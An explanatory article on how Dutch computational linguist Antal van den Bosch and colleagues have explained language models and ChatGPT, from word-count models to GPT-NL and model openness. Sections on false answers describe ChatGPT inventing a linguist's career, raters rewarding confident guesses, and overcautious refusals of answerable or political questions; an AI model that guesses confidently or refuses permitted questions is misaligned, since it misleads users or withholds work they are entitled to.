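# Antal van den Bosch's explanation of ChatGPT to Dutch audiences

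## Before ChatGPT: computers that learn language from examples

Antal van den Bosch (born 1969) is a Dutch computational linguist who builds computer programs that process language and uses them to study it. He is a professor at Utrecht University and a former director of the Meertens Institute, which documents Dutch language and culture. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. It is built on a language model, a program that uses the preceding words to give each possible next word a probability. When ChatGPT came out, Van den Bosch had spent about thirty years working on programs that learn language from examples, and he draws on that work when he explains ChatGPT to Dutch audiences.

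Van den Bosch studied in Tilburg, with an emphasis on computational linguistics, and received his doctorate in Maastricht in 1997 for research on how a computer can learn to pronounce written words. He became professor of Memory, Language and Meaning at Tilburg University in 2008 and moved to Radboud University in Nijmegen in 2011. The Meertens Institute, whose announcement gives these dates, appointed him director from 1 January 2017. He kept his Radboud chair until 2019. The University of Amsterdam (2020) then gave him a special chair with two lines of research, "AI for language, and language for AI". In September 2022 he became professor of Language, Communication and Computation at Utrecht. The university's Centre for Digital Humanities (2022) appointed him strategic adviser a month later, two months before ChatGPT appeared. He has also sat on the board of the Dutch Research Council since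 July 2023, according to *Antal van den Bosch*, a profile by the European think tank FEPS.

### Predicting the next word

The simplest language model is a table of counts. In an invented collection of Dutch text, the word *kopje* ("cup") occurs ten times, followed six times by *koffie*, three times by *thee* and once by *suiker*. Dividing each count by ten gives the model's predictions after *kopje*: 0.6 for coffee, 0.3 for tea and 0.1 for sugar. To produce text, the program picks one of these words (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the sentence and repeats the step. ChatGPT writes its answers in the same loop, although its units, called tokens, are often parts of words.

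Van den Bosch showed an audience a much larger table of this kind on 9 November 2012, in his inaugural lecture at Radboud University, *Taal in uitvoering* ("Language in Progress"). He opened with the sentence *U weet wat ik ga zeggen* ("You know what I am going to say"), then went through it word by word with a model that used counts from four billion words of Dutch and looked back at most three words. After *U* there were several thousand candidates for the next word, with *weet* sixth. After *U weet* there were 110, with *wat* eighth, and after *U weet wat* there were twelve, with *ik* sixth. The fifth word had a few dozen candidates, with *ga* ninth. For the last word, the model ranked *zeggen* second, behind *doen* ("do").

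Every word was on the list, but none was at the top, so a program that always took the first candidate would have produced a different sentence. Van den Bosch instead concluded that the model roughly predicts what is coming. He compared it to his listeners, who cannot help predicting while they listen, and called this the "expectation machine" in their heads.

He gave two modest examples of what such a model is good for, predicting words on a phone and correcting spelling. In his own experiments, people who accepted the right suggestions as they typed could skip 40 percent or more of their keystrokes. He said the model was still too cumbersome for most phones, but such suggestions have since become an ordinary part of typing. His spelling example came from the Dutch government's 1963 speech from the throne, which contains the misspelling *wetenschapelijk* (for *wetenschappelijk*, "scientific").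 Nobody seems to have noticed it at the time. The program covers up each word in turn and searches its memory for words that have occurred between the same neighbours. It found seven for this gap, including *wetenschappelijk*, which was close enough to the printed word to suggest a typing error. Van den Bosch and his colleagues had built this method into a free spelling corrector, Valkuil.net. It contains no spelling rules for this case, and the same comparison also catches confusions between two existing words, such as *zei* ("said") and *zij* ("she"), which a dictionary check misses.

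### Looking up similar cases

Plain counting fails as the context gets longer. Most strings of five words occur once or never, even in billions of words of text, and a table of counts provides no information about a string that is not in it. Memory-based learning, the method on which Van den Bosch built much of his career, deals with this by storing examples and looking up the ones most similar to each new case.

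Suppose the program has stored two examples, *zij dronk een kopje* ("she drank a cup of") followed by *thee* ("tea"), and *hij leende een kopje* ("he borrowed a cup of") followed by *suiker* ("sugar"). It now has to continue *zij leende een kopje* ("she borrowed a cup of"), which it has never stored. Each example matches three of the four words, so counting matches gives a tie. The program therefore gives more weight to positions where the word does more to narrow down what comes next. If a match on *kopje* counts for 4, a match on the verb for 3, and a match on either of the other words for 1, the tea example scores 6 and the sugar example scores 8, so the program predicts *suiker*. With a larger memory, several near examples vote on the next word, and the shares of the vote serve as probabilities.

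Nobody has told the program anything about borrowing. As Van den Bosch put it in 2012, the computer only compares new cases with old ones, giving some words more weight than others. Usefully, this means users can always trace an answer to the examples that produced it, which matters again in the memory-based language models he presented in 2025.

Van den Bosch, then a professor in Tilburg, had explained the idea to general readers four years before the Radboud lecture, when the linguist Marc van Oostendorp interviewed him about machine translation for the language magazine *Onze Taal* (2008). His group had a database of European Parliament proceedings, which human translators had put into many languages. Given a new sentence, the computer searched the database for similar sentences and tried to fit pieces of their translations together. Because the examples came from a parliament, the system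 was poor at everyday language. It regularly began a passage with *Meneer de voorzitter* ("Mr President"), which was fluent, correct Dutch but had nothing to do with the text being translated.

When asked how good such systems were, he rated them in Dutch school marks, which run to ten, with six as a pass. He gave the best general translation computers a four or a five. A few got an eight, but only on very specific material such as weather reports. He expected a five or a six within a few years, when a human translator would still have to look at the result but could skip much of the routine work. The forecast was cautious, and in 2012 he still described translation as far from solved, though much better than it had been with older methods.

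He also had a bolder expectation in *Onze Taal*, that the technique could eventually serve question-and-answer systems. Somebody would call an information line about a flight or the weather, and the computer would find the question and phrase the answer that similar questions had received. He was right about the use, since people now ask computers such questions in ordinary language. But the mechanism is different, because ChatGPT composes its reply token by token and does not need to look up any earlier answer.

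Van Oostendorp also asked whether people might work this way, and how much room that would leave for creativity. Van den Bosch said his aim was a working computer model, but that psychologists and linguists had been arriving at similar ideas. People feel they keep thinking up new things, he said, but perhaps that is an illusion. He added that "we" still had no idea how we arrive at the sentences we say.

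### What linguists could learn from a translation machine

In 2012, Google Translate handled more than sixty languages without any linguistic knowledge. The cover summary of *Taal in uitvoering* starts from this fact, which was awkward for linguists because it called into question the use of their theory if a system could translate between any pair of languages by analogy with sentences in an enormous memory. Van den Bosch replied that linguists had a good deal to learn from how these systems work internally.

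He based his argument on phrases. Translation systems of that generation did better when they translated sequences of words instead of single words. Longer sequences worked better still, because a long match supplies both the right words and their order. Each system therefore compiled a phrase book from its training texts. *Beroep* on its own can mean "profession", but a system trained on European Parliament texts listed *beroep op* with "call on", "appeal to" and "urge". The word *op* was enough to rule out "profession".

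To Dutch speakers, *een eigen huis* ("a house of one's own") means a house you have bought and do not rent, which you can't tell from the three separate words. Linguists call meaning compositional when it follows from the meanings of the parts, a principle they associate with the philosopher Gottlob Frege, and they have long argued over how compositional language is. The meaning of *een eigen huis* is partly compositional. Van den Bosch held that phrases of this type fill the phrase books because a system that has to preserve meaning needs them as units. Engineers who had no interest in the linguists' question had thus produced an answer to it, though he was careful not to call it *the* answer.

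He was right to be cautious, because phrase books of this kind also contain many sequences that are merely frequent, and storing a word with its neighbour does not prove that the pair has a meaning of its own. His better evidence came from psycholinguists, who had found that people respond to frequent multi-word phrases about as they respond to single words. This suggests that human memory also stores some phrases whole.

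This came out of a research programme Van den Bosch called Implicit Linguistics. Language programs at the time typically analysed a text's grammar, then its meaning, and only then performed the task itself. He had spent twenty years testing whether those intermediate steps help. In his doctoral research, the less theory the computer was given, the better it pronounced new words. He accepted that a program needs grammatical categories if it has to produce a grammatical analysis, but he considered them optional when both the input and the output are text, as in translation or spelling correction. ChatGPT is also a text-to-text system, and it supports his view, since its makers did not build a grammar into it.

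Van den Bosch was more reserved about meaning in the lecture. He said text-to-text processing has limits because someone wrote the text, for a reader and with a purpose. Ten people who translate the same passage will produce similar texts, but if they describe the same event, their descriptions may not have a single sentence in common. He called a text "an accidental intermediate step between writer and world", because it is one of many the writer could have produced, and said that anyone who wants to know about the writer or the world has to get past the wording.

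Van den Bosch proposed separate programs, each of which learns to answer one question from examples with known answers. One could guess where a Twitter user lived, since the single word *agge* (dialect for "if you") points strongly to Brabant. Another had learned to find where a biologist had caught a frog in a museum's field notes. A third picked out old newspaper reports about threatened strikes, having learned without being told that *rijksbemiddelaar* ("state mediator") and *dreigend* ("threatening") are good clues, especially together. His working hypothesis was that people use their knowledge of the world to reach an answer by many routes, while the computer, which largely lacks that knowledge, can get surprisingly far on small clues if someone gives it a precise problem.

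He concluded that no single system was going to solve everything, and that researchers should make as many systems as there are questions. Of his expectations, this one has proved least accurate. One large language model now translates, corrects spelling, guesses a writer's region and summarises a strike report, usually without separate training for any of these tasks. But he had called the specialised programs a fine alternative only as long as nobody managed to cram knowledge of the world into one big computer model. He had also named the rival design, the general expectation machine that never stops predicting, and had demonstrated it in his first sentence. He did not foresee in 2012 that such a machine, scaled up far enough, would take over the work of the specialised programs. After ChatGPT, he returned to the separate question of whether such a model understands what it predicts.

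### GPT-3 and the transformer

The transformer, a new type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, made the difference. A neural network processes its input through a long series of simple calculations with a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next token of a text. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After many repetitions, the transformer keeps only these numbers and has no stored examples to consult, although it can reproduce passages that appeared often in its training text.

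It also treats the context differently. After *Omdat zij geen koffie lust, bestelt zij een kopje* ("Because she doesn't like coffee, she orders a cup of"), a model that looks back three words sees only *zij een kopje* and will predict coffee. A transformer calculates how much each earlier word should count in this particular sentence, so it can give *geen koffie* a large weight even though it is several words back. In the memory-based example above, the weights depended only on a word's position. The transformer also represents words as rows of numbers. The rows for tea and coffee are similar, so what it learns about one carries over to the other.

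GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, was such a network; the T stands for transformer. Van den Bosch discussed it with the journalist Anne van den Dool in *Van forensisch onderzoek tot taalmachinetrends* (2021), a preview of the lecture he was to give on 21 October 2021 at VOGIN-IP, a Dutch conference on finding information. Thirteen years after the fours and fives, he was surprised at how far translation had come. He said systems chose their words ever more flawlessly, which he attributed to stronger computers, larger databases and more refined learning methods. He also called himself a "classical" AI researcher who had seen several waves of enthusiasm pass, and said that outsiders often mistake an old technique for a new one when it has a new jacket or far more data. That is about half true of GPT-3, since next-word prediction and neural networks were both decades old but the transformer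 was recent.

Van den Bosch came close to describing ChatGPT a year before it existed. After the first few words of a text, only a limited number of continuations are possible, and the more clichéd the text, the easier it is to guess what comes next. He told van den Dool that a computer that extracts those clichés from data can guess how a text continues so well that, after a question, it gives the answer. He described companies as being in an arms race over this ability. GPT-3 could already turn an informal letter into a formal one, or a difficult text into an easy one.

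He was less sure how much further it would go. He said translation machines would get more and more text to learn from, but there was a limit to how much they would improve, and the great challenge was still to understand the world behind a language, including its cultural rules and preferences. He did not say where that limit lay, so his forecast is hard to judge. He added that a machine that can search the whole internet for the best match gets you a long way. That describes his own parliamentary database better than it describes GPT-3, which does not search for matches.

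Van den Bosch expected these systems to reproduce the faults of their training text. He thought "garbage in, garbage out" was perhaps the biggest problem, since a system bases its answers on everything it has taken in, including racist and hateful texts. He saw learning to recognise sarcasm, emotion and toxicity as an important next step. He also worried that many users cannot question these systems critically, and thought this might make more regulation necessary. The interview does not cover fluent false statements, the fault for which ChatGPT soon became known. On creativity, he leaned towards the opposite of his 2008 view, saying that people never become wholly predictable because the point of communication is to tell each other something new.

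His last recorded comment before ChatGPT dates from 8 September 2022, twelve weeks before people in the Netherlands could try the chatbot themselves. Utrecht University lists the comment under the title *Waarom AI de Nederlandse taal nog niet voldoende beheerst*, "Why AI does not yet have a sufficient command of Dutch".

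## From late 2022: prediction, understanding and false answers

The day after ChatGPT's launch, Neerlandistiek, a website about Dutch language and literature, published an explanation of it titled *Een reis naar de eenhoorns met AI* (2022) ("A journey to the unicorns with AI"). According to the article, the system had processed hundreds of billions of words, probably mostly from the internet. About two months after the launch, ChatGPT had 100 million users, according to the University of Amsterdam's *How do you humanise talking machines (but without the bad parts)?* (2024). By then there had also been alarmed reports about pupils letting the chatbot do their homework, according to Onze Taal's *Overstelpen computers ons straks met onzin?* ("Will computers soon swamp us with nonsense?").

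### From language model to chatbot

Neerlandistiek's description also fits GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. OpenAI made ChatGPT easier to use by adding two rounds of training after the prediction training.

A model that has only learned to continue internet text may respond to "What is the capital of Friesland?" with "What is the capital of Drenthe?", because quiz questions usually come in lists. OpenAI therefore had people write example conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The model then learned to predict the assistant's lines, which was the same task as before but on a small set of texts that all showed the desired behaviour.

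In the second round, the model produced several answers to the same question, and people ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train another network to score any answer. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−d). Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The chatbot then answered many questions, and the training program adjusted the chatbot's numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable.

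After the later training, ChatGPT still picks one token at a time, but its probabilities also reflect what the raters liked. Cursor's *ChatGPT is especially good at bluffing* reports on a debate of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in March 2023. There, Victor Gijsbers, a philosopher at Leiden University, found the program incapable of answering politically sensitive or moral questions. When you asked why, it replied that people should form their own opinions. Few people on the internet respond to political questions that way, so this response probably came from the later training.

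### What Van den Bosch spoke about

Little of what Van den Bosch told newspapers and broadcasters about ChatGPT is accessible, but his lectures are easier to trace. On 16 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's launch, he gave a fully booked lecture in Utrecht with Dong Nguyen, a computer scientist who studies language and society.

Van den Bosch's 2023 lecture was titled "Humanities and AI – One answer to a million questions?" The title nearly reverses his 2012 advice to have as many systems as there are questions, though it is phrased as a question. Utrecht University's announcement, *CDH hybrid lecture* (2023), describes a field that treats language as "an endless stream of very interesting data", and large language models as the most extreme form of that view. The organisers asked whether such models help answer the old theoretical questions about language, and what role theory still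 has. Van den Bosch raised the same questions in his Radboud lecture, but the announcement does not show how he answered them in 2023.

He had been clearer about hype, telling van den Dool in 2021 that it arises when outsiders take an interest in the field and the media run off with it. He counted a first wave of enthusiasm for neural networks in the 1960s, a second in the 1990s and a third then under way. ChatGPT made the third wave much bigger. His later talks dealt with practical matters. Utrecht University's *The ILS Language & Communication research group* (2024) lists one on the usefulness of AI and readability tools, for a day on clear language organised by the Taalunie, the Dutch-Flemish language authority. He also discussed GPT-NL, the Dutch language model, in an interview that year.

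Most of the explanations that survive in print came from other Dutch researchers. Univers, the university magazine at Tilburg, where Van den Bosch used to teach, interviewed the language researchers Emiel Krahmer and Chris van der Lee. *The impact of a new 'writing robot'* takes its headline from an exam on which ChatGPT got a nine. Fourteen years earlier, Van den Bosch had given the best general translation computers a four or a five. Van der Lee expected OpenAI to build in some form of control, because a company would not want a reputation for spreading fake news on a large scale.

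### Why a fluent answer can be false

Suppose someone asks when a little-known Dutch poet published her first book. After *Zij debuteerde in* ("She made her debut in"), the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the right year and 0.175 to each of four wrong years. The program draws one of the five, weighted by probability, so the answer is wrong seven times in ten, though the Dutch is just as good.

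The probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty, but the reader sees only the year. Asking again can reveal that uncertainty. The chance that two separate answers agree is 0.3² + 4 × 0.175², or about 0.21, so the second answer will usually be a different year. Always choosing the most probable year would give the right answer in this example, since the right year has the highest probability. But when a wrong year has the highest probability, this rule gives the same wrong answer every time, and asking again no longer reveals the uncertainty.

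Gijsbers said that if you ask ChatGPT ten times for the capital of the Netherlands, it will answer Amsterdam nine times and Rotterdam once. He had a point, since you would expect that result if Rotterdam had a probability of about 0.1. Models now rarely get a fact wrong when it appears in so many texts, but they have more trouble with people and events that few texts mention.

One such person was a linguist who looked himself up and described the result in the Wynia's Week article *Dit computerprogramma schrijft zelf verhalen maar erg intelligent zijn die niet* ("This computer program writes its own stories, but they aren't very intelligent"). ChatGPT described him as a professor, first in Utrecht and then in Leiden, with a Vici grant and a Spinoza Prize, two of the highest distinctions in Dutch science. He is not a professor and has no ties to Utrecht, and the Spinoza Prize went to Eveline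 Crone, who studies the brain in Leiden. But each of these claims is likely to appear in a text about a successful Dutch academic, which is how a model can produce them. He wrote that ChatGPT just grabs at random from a gigantic ball pit of texts. That is a little unfair, because random grabbing would not have produced such a believable career.

The ratings do not reliably correct this. A rater who doesn't know when the poet made her debut cannot penalize a wrong year, and may well prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance. Gijsbers said that ChatGPT was not designed for truthfulness, probably because OpenAI did not consider it important. The claim about design is fair, since neither the prediction training nor the ratings check statements directly against the facts. The explanation is a guess about OpenAI's motives, and the difficulty of building such a check explains the result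 just as well.

Jelle Zuidema, a language technologist and cognitive scientist who spoke at the same debate, said ChatGPT was bluffing in these cases, filling the gap with nonsense and citing no source. Microsoft's new Bing looked for sources first, he said, and although it did not always choose them well, users could at least check where the information came from. Van den Bosch had claimed the same advantage for memory-based learning in 2012, because its users could trace every answer to stored examples.

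Jacobs and van Mulken (2023), two researchers at Radboud University, ruled ChatGPT out as a source of knowledge because of the missing check. In *Heb je een goed idee?* ("Do you have a good idea?"), they argued that its results cannot meet the scientific demands of integrity and reproducibility. The poet's changing debut year illustrates the problem with reproducibility. The objection is much weaker, however, when someone can verify the result independently of the model that produced it.

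### Guessing in 2026

The warning that a model can be wrong in perfect Dutch dates from ChatGPT's first months, and models have improved greatly since. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the remaining problem with AA-Omniscience, a test that asks factual questions and allows a model to decline. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

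The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is the rate multiplied by the share it fails to answer correctly. A rate of 60 percent therefore does not mean that 60 percent of the model's answers are false.

A hypothetical model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 60 percent gives wrong answers to 12 of the other 20 and declines eight. Another hypothetical model, with 50 correct answers and a rate of 4 percent, gives two wrong answers and declines 48 questions. Many people would prefer the first model for a pub quiz and the second for a medical file.

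A model can produce "I don't know" token by token, just as it produces a year, so next-word prediction alone does not determine how often it guesses. Developers can train a model to decline more often, but an overly cautious model will also decline questions it could have answered.

A lower error rate helps readers most if they cannot spot the remaining errors themselves, and there is evidence that good style makes errors harder to spot. Communication scientists at Radboud University compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. This suggests that eloquence made up for the errors, which is worrying because language models are eloquent on every subject. It does not show that users missed the errors altogether, since the systems differed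 in both style and accuracy.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found something similar in the United States. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). A conversational style weakened their usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Tools for checking the answers helped restore some scepticism.

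Dutch universities are still dealing with the consequences. In the summer of 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for higher education disputes, cleared a student of fraud although his thesis contained AI hallucinations. Two other students lost their cases. According to Vox's *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* (2026) ("AI in a thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court"), the court requires good evidence of AI fraud, and in one case it unusually did its own Google search to check the thesis. Van den Bosch's university launched a chatbot based on ChatGPT that September. Bergshoeff (2026) reports in *Meer digitale autonomie* ("More digital autonomy") that the university warned students that language models can make mistakes and invent information.

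### The dispute over understanding

ChatGPT's own answers are weak evidence of whether it understands its users. MPI TalkLing's *ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying?*, a blog post from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, opens with the chatbot replying that it does understand. When asked about its intelligence, ChatGPT gave a more modest answer, describing what it could not do as a large language model. A critic in the Dutch computing magazine Computable noted that its makers had paid close attention to such questions. Training can produce either reply, whether or not ChatGPT understands.

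The argument that ChatGPT doesn't understand language starts from what people use language for. People speak to let others know what is on their minds, and listeners have to work out what they mean. Katrien Beuls of the University of Namur and Paul Van Eecke of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel hold that children learn language this way. Computable reports that they describe children playing, experimenting and trying to interpret the intentions of the people around them. They propose AI agents that learn a language in a similar way.

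GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT learned from text alone, so they predicted *thee* ("tea") without any exposure to the drink itself. On this view, more text would not help, because the connection between the word and the drink is not in the text. Critics call such a model a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning. In 2023 Zuidema took a related but more practical view. He thought these models would change the world by predicting what a possible answer needs, without any capacity for independent, logical thought.

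The opposing argument is that training a model to predict words leads it to represent how things behave. After *Zij liet het glas op de tegels vallen en het* ("She dropped the glass on the tiles and it"), *brak* ("broke") is a good guess. It is a poor guess if a cushion replaces the tiles, and a worse one if a rubber ball replaces the glass. There are too many combinations of objects and floors to memorise. Training keeps whatever adjustments improve the predictions, and beyond some point a representation of how things behave improves them more than another memorised phrase does.

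Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) tested this on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to fit it. So learning to predict can produce a representation of what the symbols are about. But Othello has only 64 squares, and the experiment doesn't show how far the result extends to subjects such as grief or Dutch politics.

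Both sides can accept that the model learned by predicting tokens, but they differ on what follows from that. According to Neerlandistiek's *Taalmodellen kunnen niet niet* (2023) ("Language models can't not"), the principle is very simple, but the computer works out which aspects of the context matter, and there are so many that nobody can grasp the whole result, including the people who made it. The popular description "it only predicts the next word" is correct about the task, but you cannot deduce from the task what the network has learned in order to perform it.

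Walter Daelemans is a Flemish computational linguist who wrote the textbook *Memory-Based Language Processing* with Van den Bosch. In *ChatGPT*, an article subtitled "poet or thinker?", Daelemans (2023) judged that ChatGPT's poetry, imitations of style and language games far surpassed those of earlier models. But he asked whether you can call a model creative if it has no intentions, consciousness or even the will to communicate. In slides for a 2024 talk, he credited language models with knowledge of the world and simple reasoning, but listed intentionality, consciousness and complex reasoning among the things "(not yet) observed". Van Oostendorp, who had interviewed Van den Bosch in 2008, did not measure chatbots against humans. In *That's Why I Happily Write With My Chatbot*, Van Oostendorp (2024) compared his astonishment to that of a biologist who finds life on Mars, perhaps only single-celled,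 but undeniably life.

Complex reasoning did not stay on Daelemans's list for long. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Radboud University reports that OpenAI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Nobody knew the answer to that problem, whereas Olympiad problems are set by people who already know the answers.

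AI systems can also write computer-checked proofs. Every step is written in a formal language, and a separate program rejects any step that does not follow, however plausible it sounds. A system can guess wrong many times, which takes time but leaves no false step in the finished proof.

These systems still write one token at a time. Developers have also added training on tasks with checkable answers, in which a model tries many solutions and the training program reinforces the ones that work. The description people heard in 2022, that ChatGPT "only predicts words", was correct about how it produces text but gave them no way to foresee these developments. It can also easily lead to bad forecasts, such as the claim by the critic in Computable that ChatGPT was a dead end on the road to general AI.

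The proofs have not ended the dispute, because a system that proves theorems may still have no intentions. In 2026 the columnist Ilyas Nasrullah was still warning, on NPO Radio 1's *Kunstmatige intelligentie belooft veel* ("Artificial intelligence promises a lot"), against trusting systems that answer convincingly without understanding what they say. In July, researchers from psychology, linguistics, philosophy and AI met in Amsterdam for the University of Amsterdam's workshop *Do LLMs understand language?* (2026). Han van der Maas, a psychologist at the university, recounts in *Wat als AI heel goed in wetenschap blijkt te zijn?* ("What if AI turns out to be very good at science?") that he asked Claude for a simulation to test an explanation of a pattern in reading data, and Claude suggested that a mathematical approach might be possible. He had not yet submitted the result, because he no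 longer knew who the author was.

Van den Bosch's statements, all made before ChatGPT, place him somewhere between the two camps. In 2012 he held that a text is only an accidental step between writer and world, and in 2021 he still called understanding that world the great challenge. Both remarks fit the critics' view. But he had also spent decades showing how much a computer can learn from examples without any theory of grammar, and Daelemans now calls language models an existence proof that language can be learned from data. Linguists still have to explain how a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that went into ChatGPT.

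## From 2023: who may inspect and change a language model

The developer of a language model decides which texts it is trained on and who may inspect it. From 2023, Van den Bosch wrote about this power with two colleagues at Utrecht, the media scholar José van Dijck and Fabian Ferrari, who studies the governance of AI. Their first article, *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch, 2023), appeared as a comment in Nature Machine Intelligence. A foundation model is a large general model on which companies build many applications, as OpenAI built ChatGPT on its GPT models.

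They were worried about knowledge, because researchers check a result by repeating the work behind it. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the training of GPT-4, since the company had not disclosed which texts it used. The three wanted such models to become both open and public. AlgoSoc's *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (2023), a summary from a research programme that Van Dijck helps lead, defines a model as open if others can inspect it in detail and replicate it, and as public if society treats it as a utility for everyone. A free chatbot with secret training data isn't open, even though everyone can use it for as long as the company allows. An open model that anyone may download is still hardly public if only a large company can afford to run it.

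The three also briefed the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. According to Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI*, they pointed out that lawmakers had not yet specified which technical details companies must hand over, or to whom. They wanted independent researchers to have access to clearly defined layers of information. Because a handful of American and Chinese companies dominated the field, they did not expect rules to be enough and called public investment in alternatives indispensable. Their example was BLOOM, an open model covering 46 languages, though not Dutch, that an international group of researchers had released in 2022.

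### Three conditions

In their second article, *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), the same three authors proposed conditions that any oversight of these systems must meet. They wanted people to see generative AI as something a society can negotiate over, instead of a mysterious force that threatens humanity. Ferrari then worked out the conditions in a chapter he wrote alone for *Governing the Digital Society* (2025).

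A system is observable if a regulator can establish what it consists of and follow it as it changes. This requires a legal definition of the system and a way to detect it. Ferrari compares AI with genetically modified crops, which inspectors can follow from farm to table only because the law labels them and a test can identify them. The chatbot is the visible part of an AI system. It runs on a foundation model, which in turn depends on data centres and chips, often from other companies. A regulator who looks only at ChatGPT will miss a change in the model that affects hundreds of other products.

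Inspectability concerns access to the model itself. Ferrari attributes a scheme of five layers to his joint research with Van den Bosch and Van Dijck: the training texts, the extra texts for fine-tuning (later training for a particular task), the design of the network, the weights (the numbers set by training), and the computer code for training and producing output. Each layer requires a different kind of inspection. For example, an inspector can search the texts for a name, but has to run the weights to learn anything from them.

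Suppose someone complains that a chatbot has revealed details from a medical file. If the chatbot runs on GPT-3.5, the closed model behind the first ChatGPT, an outside inspector can question it and read any documentation OpenAI has published. Ferrari reports that OpenAI trained the model on about 300 billion words from Wikipedia, other public sources and undisclosed sources. The inspector therefore can't search the training texts for the file, and it proves little if the chatbot doesn't repeat the details. OpenAI may also have changed the model since the complaint.

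The inspector can download BLOOM's design, weights and code, and repeat the test as often as necessary on a copy that stays the same. But the inspector may still be unable to reconstruct the exact training texts, because developers of open models often name the collections they used without explaining how they selected and cleaned the texts.

The last condition, modifiability, means that someone can change the system for a public reason, such as protecting the patient. Before training, the developer can simply remove the file. Ferrari considers it pointless to edit the weights by hand after training, because this would probably just make the model worse. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can teach the model to refuse questions about the patient, but it doesn't guarantee that every trace of the file is gone. To guarantee that, the developer has to train the model again without the file.

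Ferrari is also wary of who orders changes to a model, because that power is only as democratic as the regulator who holds it. China requires labels on AI-generated content and forbids people to remove them, and he argues that such a measure serves censorship there.

### Misuse and secrecy

Critics of openness say it also helps people with bad intentions. If anyone can download a model, anyone can try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Ferrari accepts much of this. Stanford University took its open model Alpaca offline over safety concerns, and he thinks a closed model with good safeguards can be preferable to an open one without them. But he says there are many steps between open and closed, such as giving selected researchers access first or providing access through the developer's own servers. Server access works for inspection, but it gives up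 some of the independence that made BLOOM attractive, because the developer decides what researchers can run.

Companies also say that their training data and methods are trade secrets. Ferrari replies that firms in a competitive industry have strong reasons to stay opaque, so voluntary disclosure will achieve little. With the five layers, a regulator can demand one layer for one purpose without making the company publish everything. For example, the inspector in the medical case needs to search the training texts but does not need the training code.

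Ferrari finished his chapter in December 2023, when it was still unclear whether the AI Act would cover foundation models. The Act does cover them, and since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. That settles part of the question the three had raised with the ministry, but independent researchers did not get a general right of access.

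### GPT-NL, a public alternative

The ministry that received their advice also paid for a Dutch model, GPT-NL. The applied research institute TNO announced in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) that it would build the model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, on a budget of 13.5 million euros. In June 2024 SURF published an interview with Van den Bosch, "AI lets scientists work magic with language". He talked about his career, the future of AI and GPT-NL, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *SURF interview*.

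The builders trained GPT-NL from scratch, because an existing model might have been trained on texts of unknown origin. They requested texts instead of scraping them. The association of commercial news publishers supplied 25 years of news. Other contributors include the Dutch central bank and the Utrecht archives, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). The national library provided old Dutch texts free of copyright, as CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) reports. The builders removed or anonymised personal data before training. Part of the revenue goes to the suppliers.

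Training began in June 2025. It used 88 Nvidia H100 chips and made three passes through about 540 billion tokens, each taking about six weeks, according to a presentation by GPT-NL (2026). For the next stage, teaching the model to follow instructions, one person wrote a request and another wrote the response. This produced about 10,000 examples, a number the builders considered quite small. The work was also hard for the writers, and their simplified texts were not good enough.

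By February 2026 GPT-NL was better at summarising than GPT-3, according to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) ("The development of GPT-NL"). That is a modest result for 2026, but about 25 people achieved it on a small budget. The first five trials included Gem, a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use, and a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) points out that the Ministry of the Interior financed three of the trials and that two of GPT-NL's own builders ran the others, so they are weak evidence of demand elsewhere. Under TNO's internal rule for AI, "Copilot, unless", staff use Microsoft's product by default and GPT-NL for work that is too sensitive for Copilot.

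GPT-NL scores well on some of the five layers. TNO publishes the code and promised to release the copyright-free texts, along with a description of the protected ones. However, TNO's *GPT‑NL* states that the weights come under a controlled licence, so that the builders know who is using the model and can tell them when something changes. In the 2023 sense of "open", GPT-NL is therefore far more open than GPT-3.5 but less open than BLOOM, although TNO had announced it as an open model.

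The licence makes sense because suppliers may withdraw their texts. But the builders cannot retrain the model each time one does. A newspaper that withdraws is still paid until the next version comes out, and its articles remain part of the current version's training until then. The same limit on modification applied to the medical file, and GPT-NL's builders have dealt with it by contract.

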